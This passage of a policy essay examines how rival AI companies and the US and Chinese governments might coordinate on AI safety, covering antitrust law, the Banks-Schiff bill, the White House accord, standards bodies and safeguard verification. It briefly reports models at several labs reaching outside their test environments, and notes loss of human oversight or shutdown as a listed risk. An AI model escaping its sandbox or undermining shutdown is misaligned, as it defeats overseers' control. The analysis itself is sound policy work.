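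There is some evidence that rivals do copy each other's safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's within months of its own in 2023, and some companies later added filters against biological weapons. Anthropic also credits such policies with helping to shape laws in California, New York and the EU. But this is Anthropic's own account, and rivals may have acted partly for other reasons. The company also admits that it failed to win the wider agreement about risks it had hoped for.

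Amodei concedes a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards more powerful AI. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even the best current safety practices far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

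Competition for a good reputation works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can compare two published policies, but can't easily find out which company guards its weights better. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, access similar to what its employees have. If the evaluators published their findings and rivals gave them similar access, companies would have more reason to compete on protections that customers never notice.

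## Agreements among rival companies, and the limits of competition law

Alder and Hazel, the hypothetical companies each deciding whether to add a filter, could sign a contract in which both promise to add it. Neither would then lose customers to the other because of the filter. But competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) restricts promises between rivals, because companies have often used them to raise prices or keep others out of a market.

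### From shared warnings to a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. These include price fixing and, usually, agreements to produce or sell less.

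| Form of cooperation | What each company gives up | Likely view of a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat reports | Almost nothing | Usually lawful |
| Sharing test methods | A little independence in research | Usually lawful |
| Common minimum safeguards | The freedom to win customers by blocking less | Uncertain, depending on the details |
| Joint limits on releases or pace | Sales | Possibly illegal per se |

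Companies can exchange warnings at little legal risk because each remains free to decide what to do about them. Since 2015, a US statute has exempted sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law. But it covers traditional cybersecurity, not newer risks such as distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Shared testing is also fairly safe under competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. Testing a rival's unreleased model reveals roughly what the rival is about to sell, and two companies that knew this about each other could quietly coordinate their launches.

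A promise to adopt the same filter goes further because it takes a choice away from customers. A virologist whose work Alder's filter kept blocking could no longer switch to Hazel. The companies would answer that the filter makes the public safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* A shared filter is probably easier to defend than the engineers' ban on bidding, since Alder and Hazel could still compete on price and every other feature of their models.

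The legal risk is greatest when companies agree to delay their products. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a danger test, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. If each company decided for itself to pause, under public pressure, a court would have no agreement to condemn. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be more defensible. The auditor would run the tests and trigger the pauses, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

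Inspections, duties to notify one another and penalties for cheating make companies confident that their rivals will keep an agreement. The same features would help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed and what it required. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Just Security credits the forum with a series of such exchanges. It is hard to know how much misuse they have stopped, partly because warnings work best when they are kept from attackers.

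Distillation shows where the members' cooperation stops. Evidence of a single campaign may be spread across several companies. A reseller that opens 50 accounts with each of six providers may look ordinary to each of them, but the pattern could become obvious if they compared network addresses and hashed prompts. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

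Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, as Just Security acknowledges, and a company that dislikes helping its rivals can easily cite antitrust concerns instead.

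Some of this caution is justified. If all six members shared a list of suspects and closed every account on it, an honest customer on the list would lose access to most of the leading American models and might never learn why. Antitrust lawyers would call this a group boycott. The list would also miss some hostile actors, because xAI (now part of SpaceX) and all start-ups are outside the forum.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

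On 23 July 2026 two US senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, introduced a bill to give such cooperation a firmer legal basis. Banks presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), but it covers much more than that. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk:

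- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where it seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above
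- weaknesses that let intruders create one of these risks, or that benefit one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information about these risks and assist one another with software, data or staff. For instance, Alder could send Hazel the fingerprints of a distiller's prompts or lend it an engineer to repair a filter. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, as long as they first sent the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of several companies that want to let the government examine their models for longer than 30 days but fear falling behind if they do so alone.

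The clause on sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising it, boycotts, or exchanging information about prices or costs. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit the use of that information for other purposes. In a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that other purposes played no more than an "insubstantial part". Even then, the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall risk, such as one that delayed a model useful to people who repair software.

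The bill is looser about joint delays, because its list of forbidden practices applies only to the sharing clause. Price-fixing would still be illegal, since it doesn't delay anything, but an agreement to limit the "use" of AI could shut out a whole class of customers, much as a boycott would. The text also doesn't limit these agreements to the companies' own models. Alder and a cloud company could agree not to host Birch's open-weight model, and argue that they were preventing it from helping with chemical weapons. A court might well doubt that this was their real motive, because Alder would gain customers, but Birch could be out of business before the court ruled.

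Birch might not find out about the agreement, because the Justice Department would have to keep the notice secret. The department would not have to approve the delay, and the bill sets no waiting period or end date. Felstead had suggested in March that any exemption for limits on output should be transparent, temporary and open to review, but the bill provides only for review.

The Just Security article is more favourable and calls abuse highly unlikely. It was written by people who advised the sponsors on the bill through the Law Reform Institute, which had drafted a similar proposal the year before.

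Bob Latta, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, had also tried to attach an exemption to other legislation. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have protected exchanges of information meant to coordinate a delay, whereas the July bill protects the agreement itself. By late August the House version had not moved past referral to the Judiciary Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A US exemption wouldn't bind the European Commission, which enforces the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements.

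### The dispute over a waiver

The argument became more public in September, when Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was legally difficult and would need government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk responded favourably.

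Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that dominant firms would define the rules. Cohere is much smaller than the companies Amodei wants to bring together and isn't in the Frontier Model Forum. It has a commercial interest in resisting rules written by its larger rivals. The Banks-Schiff bill would let Cohere cooperate on the same terms as anyone else, but wouldn't entitle it to join the other companies' talks.

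The details of an agreement on pace could matter a great deal to a company like Cohere. A fixed ceiling on capability would hold back the leaders while Cohere caught up, whereas a limit on how much each company could improve in a year would keep them all in their present order. Both would slow the frontier, and the companies making the agreement would choose between them. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, although he thinks Amodei is sincere.

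Others deny that the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Existing law already lets the companies share many warnings, and each can slow down on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Felstead points out that if Congress ordered every frontier developer to stop at a certain capability, obeying would not be a conspiracy. The companies could therefore ask for a public rule instead of an exemption that lets them agree on their own.

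Supporters of an exemption reply that the alternatives are too slow or too weak. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can ask them about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. New guidelines would help, but would not stop a customer or a state from suing. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to sharing information about threats, but companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed an exemption for such sharing the following year.

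The 2015 law is a precedent for exempting warnings and technical help, where speed matters and competitors give up little. It is a much weaker precedent for joint delays, because it did not let software companies agree to hold back their products. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism for safety agreements but opposes a general exemption.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its "four layers of controls and audits":

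| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company | Monitor models during training and use |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure that someone acts on them |

The first layer, on dangerous capabilities, requires companies to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensure that the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The hacking requirement responds to recent accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which models reached outside their test environments. None of the four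 layers sets a capability threshold or requires specific safeguards against terrorists or criminals, such as identity checks.

The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If Alder designed its filter to stop 95% of malicious requests and Hazel designed its own to stop 40%, both could pass the audit.

Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the accord. No smaller or foreign developer signed either, so it leaves out Cohere, Mistral and the Chinese companies behind most of the leading open-weight models. xAI, which is outside the forum and had received a failing grade for safety that summer, did sign.

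Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord creates no legal duties, and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

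The signatories disagree with some of the accord's supporters about what should follow. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated the work as finished. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. All six companies gain if a short voluntary text persuades Congress to delay a stricter law, but the accord could still improve safety at any signatory that previously had no outside auditor.

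The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The president's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from the Sherman Act. The Justice Department would probably not sue over talks the president had encouraged, but customers and state attorneys general could sue if the companies began to discuss release dates.

### Who votes on a standard, and who pays

Auditors can compare companies only if they apply the same criteria to each one. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects, hosts it. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, assessment results should be reusable, so a hospital and a government could rely on the same assessment of a model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic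 are reportedly planning a standards body of their own.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify who will vote on Appia's criteria or who will pay for the work. Votes on standards can decide which products stay on the market. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of an American fire-safety association with 230 new members, who helped defeat a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The vote was 394 to 390. The pipe makers argued that antitrust law did not apply to their campaign, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1988 (*Allied Tube v. Indian Head*).

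An AI standards body could produce a similar result without a packed meeting. Suppose three founders have two votes each and five smaller members have one each. With six of the 11 votes, the founders could require that every developer be able to close a customer's account. Birch could never meet this standard, because anyone can run its model without an account. The standard would have no legal force, but hospitals and government agencies might refuse to buy a model that failed it.

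Fees, like the cost of testing, could be split equally or in proportion to revenue. Equal fees would burden small members most, while proportional fees would make the body depend on its largest members.

Karpf sees a similar dependence in the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. If AI companies paid evaluators as much as their own staff, the evaluators would depend on the companies they were judging. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. A standards body could reduce the danger by taking some public money, publishing its votes and giving seats to users and independent researchers, though more seats would probably make it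 slower.

### A secret that two rivals kept

Rivals can sometimes cooperate without a standards body or an exemption. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods.

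They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat.

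Agreement was easier here than in the filter example because the companies gave up little by staying silent. Neither had to withdraw a product or turn away a customer, while publishing the methods could have endangered both companies' own data. They lost some scientific credit, but a joint statement let them share the rest, and neither had to fear that the other would announce the discovery first. If either published its method, the other would know at once, whereas Hazel could weaken its filter without Alder noticing. The secret also only has to last until people have replaced the vulnerable cryptography with the newer standards. Because the companies limited only what they published, a court would have little reason to see a restriction on output.

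But the secret may not last that long. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third could find them too. The secret could also get out if the companies released the models they were testing and a customer got one of them to find the weaknesses again. Anthropic and OpenAI could agree to hold such models back until most of the internet had switched, but a joint limit on releases is the kind of agreement most likely to be illegal.

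## Agreements between rival states on denying AI to others

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in cryptography, and it briefed Britain, an ally. Deciding whether to warn a rival such as China is harder, because Chinese banks may depend on the same algorithms, but Chinese spies could exploit the weaknesses before anyone replaced the algorithms. Antitrust law doesn't stop governments from making agreements with each other. But no court can force a powerful state to keep an agreement, so these agreements last mainly when each side gains by keeping them or can tell when the other has stopped complying.

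### Non-state groups and partner states

The United States and China already have advanced weapons programmes, so an AI model adds less to their power than to a small group's. Both also have much to lose, because a pathogen released in one country could reach the other within days. A paper from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that neither country benefits if small groups can acquire capabilities that once required an advanced state laboratory. Another paper from the centre calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

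A small group's attack could also set the United States and China against each other. Suppose a gang in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down an American port. Investigators might find traces of the model and suspect the Chinese government, even though it had no part in the attack.

The two governments already cooperate against drug traffickers, although they have long quarrelled over Chinese exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese summary of their summit that September, attributes dozens of arrests in both countries to joint police work.

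Cooperation is harder when the hostile actor is a state. China has a defence treaty with North Korea and has bought most of Iran's oil exports in recent years. If China denied AI to either, it would lose trade and influence, and much of the benefit would go to the United States and its allies. The United States would have the same problem if China asked it to keep advanced models from Taiwan's armed forces.

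Rival states can still agree to deny others a particular weapon. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported that the two countries shared the goal of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons and agreed that Iran cannot have one. More nuclear-armed states would endanger China too, and a promise about warheads does not restrict ordinary trade. It is harder to separate the military uses of a general-purpose AI model from its civilian ones. The same model could help an Iranian hospital and an Iranian weapons laboratory, so a rule that kept it from the laboratory would probably keep it from the hospital as well.

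Some groups are hard to classify. Iran arms militias in other countries, and some hackers both work for a government and steal for themselves. Governments also disagree about who is a terrorist. China blames the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, for attacks, and it objected when the United States removed the group from one of its terrorism lists in 2020.

### Two precedents from nuclear weapons

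In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It obliges every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed to make them. Less than three months earlier, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Agreement was possible partly because the resolution required little of the great powers, none of which had to give up a weapon. The text defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority, so the Council didn't have to agree on a list of terrorist groups. The drafters removed a reference to intercepting shipments because China disliked it. Each state writes its own laws and reports on them to a committee that can't punish states for weak laws. Pakistan, then a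 Council member, voted in favour even though it objected to fifteen countries legislating for all the others.

A resolution on AI could copy much of this by obliging every state to outlaw the use of AI to make such weapons, while leaving each one to choose its own controls on developers. States would find it easiest to agree on vague controls. A duty to take "appropriate" measures, for example, might change very little, because it would let China go on publishing model weights and let the United States keep its voluntary review.

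The Nuclear Suppliers Group dealt with sales to states. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for exports. A supplier that imposed strict conditions alone could have lost orders to the others, just as Alder, the hypothetical AI company, could lose customers if it alone adopted a filter. The two superpowers could agree during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. There were also few suppliers, and their goods were bulky and hard to hide.

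States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group called it a cartel. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and developing countries complained that the sellers had added conditions of their own. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group made an exception to allow nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the treaty. Pakistan, which hadn't signed either, called the exception discriminatory and wanted the same treatment. China had joined the group in 2004 but kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that it had agreed to do so before joining.

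Chips are the part of AI most like reactors, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Models are not much like reactors, because if one supplier refused a buyer, the buyer could download another supplier's model.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, described the consensus as very limited and reported no agreement. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute this partly to a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. One of the American delegation's leaders, Tarun Chhabra, now heads national security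 at Anthropic.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The channel opened in Geneva lapsed when the US administration changed.

Non-state actors became a prominent concern after Claude Mythos Preview alarmed banks and governments in April 2026. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

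After Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, China's commerce ministry announced that the United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI. Officials had reportedly discussed distillation in July, so the ministry presumably meant the first formal dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of trade consultations. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

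Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published almost the same two commitments: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

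Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What officials added |
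|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries, with no agreement | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | US fact sheet without any reference to AI; Chinese confirmation of a future dialogue | A protocol on non-state actors (Bessent) |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Alerts about national security incidents (Bessent) |
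| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China's account, which calls for AI to stay under human control | Humans in military decisions (Bessent) |

None of the 2026 documents is a signed agreement on AI. Each government issued its own summary, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese summary records a plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but that memorandum is between the two militaries.

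Neither government appears to have published the protocol on non-state actors, and it may never have existed as a document. Bessent announced it, but five days later China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The September commitments don't mention a protocol or non-state actors. On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two sides "expect to exchange" best practices for testing models, as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The idea may have become part of the dialogue, or officials may be working on a text in private.

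Unwritten understandings can still matter. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that in Lima neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because each had its own reasons to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But an unwritten understanding can't settle a dispute about what each side promised. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work.

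### What the two leaders say in public

While Bessent negotiated, Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department). In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

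Trump's statements and Bessent's talks are partly compatible. The two governments could set up a telephone line between their capitals without creating a global regulator, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue as long as it did not "drift toward global governance". But a protocol that kept models from terrorists would have to include some requirements for American developers. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether Bessent could deliver that while the president was telling voters that he had added no guardrails.

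Xi sounds more willing. In Washington he said that the two countries should ensure that the development of AI is "always under human control", Roytburg reports. He also wanted them to guard together against its malicious use, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A promise of human control doesn't address that second aim, because a terrorist who uses a model to plan an attack has it under human control.

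Guarding against malicious use conflicts more directly with China's policy on open weights. The Chinese government tolerates the release of powerful open models, which neither it nor the developers can take back from a hostile actor. A serious effort to keep models from non-state groups would probably require China to restrict some of these releases, while American companies that sell hosted models could mostly carry on. Chinese officials therefore have a commercial reason to prefer general wording in an agreement, and also a political one, because open models earn China goodwill abroad.

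In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. A government that joins to get Chinese models may be unhappy if Beijing later agrees with Washington to publish fewer of them.

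### Chips, access and standards

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The security argument is that China's armed forces and intelligence agencies could use the chips, and that with fewer chips, Chinese developers will build fewer powerful models. The restrictions also help American AI developers, whose Chinese competitors have less computing power, and Chinese chip makers, who face less competition at home. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has lost some sales because of the restrictions.

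By May 2026 the US government had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, according to Lawder. In November Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence and that orders had been few. NCUSCR (2026), a US organisation that promotes relations with China, describes a "chip tax" on such sales. The tax gives the US government a financial interest in sales that its security officials might prefer to stop.

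Chip controls do little to stop the actors Bessent's protocol was meant to stop. A terrorist group doesn't need thousands of chips to run or alter a model that someone else has trained. The controls can slow a state or large company that wants to train its own model, and they might indirectly help against terrorists by reducing the number of powerful open-weight models. But Beijing would say, with some justification, that this holds back Chinese industry.

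Loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. In principle China could offer to restrict open-weight releases in return for better chips. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any such trade and want the two subjects kept apart. If safety measures could be traded for chips, each government would have a reason to delay measures it would otherwise take for its own protection. But keeping the subjects apart is difficult in practice. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

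Access to models causes a similar dispute. Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to repair their software, expanded to 15 countries but included no Chinese institution. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic had a strong security reason, since a model that finds flaws for a Chinese bank could also find them for Chinese intelligence. Chinese users still benefited when participants repaired software used worldwide, but participants had little reason to search software used only in China, which criminals with a similar model could attack. The analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda.

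The two countries also compete to write technical standards. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that when a country's standards spread abroad, exporting becomes easier for its own companies and more expensive for those of other countries. The paper also warns that Chinese standards can include political criteria. A safety benchmark from a think tank under China's industry ministry tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. A foreign government that adopted the whole benchmark would be testing whether models follow Chinese censorship as well as whether they are dangerous.

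American officials want to set the terms too. Bessent said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". He also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead. Cai Cuihong, an AI governance scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that same day that China would not passively join frameworks that the United States alone had defined. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* also reports her warning that security should not become an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

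Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to take part in international bodies so that it can shape them. The administration is reluctant and has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Staying out of these bodies may protect American companies from foreign rules, but it also lets China write more of those rules.

### The debate at the Security Council

When the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, Pakistan, again a member of the Council, repeated the complaint that states had made about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, warning against using safety measures to deny countries technology. Roytburg interprets this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones. Pakistan has an interest in cheap Chinese technology, but its experience with the suppliers' group also gives it reason to expect that the countries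 writing the rules will make exceptions for their friends.

Pakistan's foreign minister also called for humans to retain judgement and control over AI, so Pakistan wasn't rejecting safety rules altogether. Supplier countries could meet its objection by offering something in return for restrictions, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with peaceful nuclear technology. For example, they could refuse to export the weights of models that give strong help with biological weapons, but guarantee poorer countries affordable hosted access to those models for medicine. A government that used the service would still depend on a foreign company that could cut it off.

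At the same meeting, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that they would build a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

The ban would be easy to agree on because it would add little to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its members to make such weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors. But states can secretly break a ban that has no inspections, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

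A ban could still be a useful basis for further duties, such as testing every frontier model for biological uplift before release. But those duties would divide countries in a way the ban does not. If a model failed the test, a company like Alder could add a filter, while Birch, which publishes its weights, might have to withhold its model. Amodei's company sells hosted models, and he has argued that China should not become the dominant AI power. Chinese officials will probably consider both facts when they judge the later steps, though neither makes his first step a bad one.

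MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States and China shouldn't negotiate restrictions yet. They propose regular meetings at which technical experts share ways to test for and reduce a short list of dangers from AI models, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, whether or not the other did the same. The experts could also work on making open-weight models safer, but the United States wouldn't press China to stop publishing them.

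This approach mostly avoids the problem of trust, because a Chinese laboratory that learns a better way to filter biology requests gains from using it even if no American company does. But the approach can't do much about safeguards that put a developer at a disadvantage unless its rivals adopt them too. A developer that already knows how to filter requests but fears losing customers needs assurance that its rivals will also filter them.

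Even technical exchanges can give away secrets. A detailed test of whether an AI model will help someone make a nerve agent, for example, has to describe the most important steps. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued in July that the US-China talks serve American interests by revealing China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China's delegation can learn the same things about the United States, so each side has reason to withhold its best methods.

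Others suspect that the talks and the warnings about AI are ways to gain an advantage over a rival. Wong and Fedasiuk believe that China wins diplomatic credit from governance talks even if its engagement is more show than substance. Trump dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States, and Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators claim Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race.

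These suspicions are partly right, since both governments openly want to lead. But a state, like a company, can gain an advantage from a rule that also protects people. A government would give stronger evidence of bad faith if it refused a measure that cost it nothing commercially, such as making its DNA suppliers screen orders, while demanding measures that mainly burdened its rival.

### What one state could check about the other

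The safeguards on a hosted model are fairly easy to test from outside. Suppose a Chinese inspector sends Alder's model 100 dangerous requests and the model blocks all of them. A model that let 3% through would block all 100 only about one time in 20, so the inspector can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the inspector would need about 3,000 requests without a failure. Even then, an attacker might know a trick that the inspector hadn't tried.

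The inspector would also need an account, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have to make an exception to their restrictions on China. A company that knew which accounts belonged to inspectors could apply stricter filters to them than to everyone else. A neutral laboratory with ordinary-looking accounts would reduce that problem, but it couldn't test a model that a government was using in secret.

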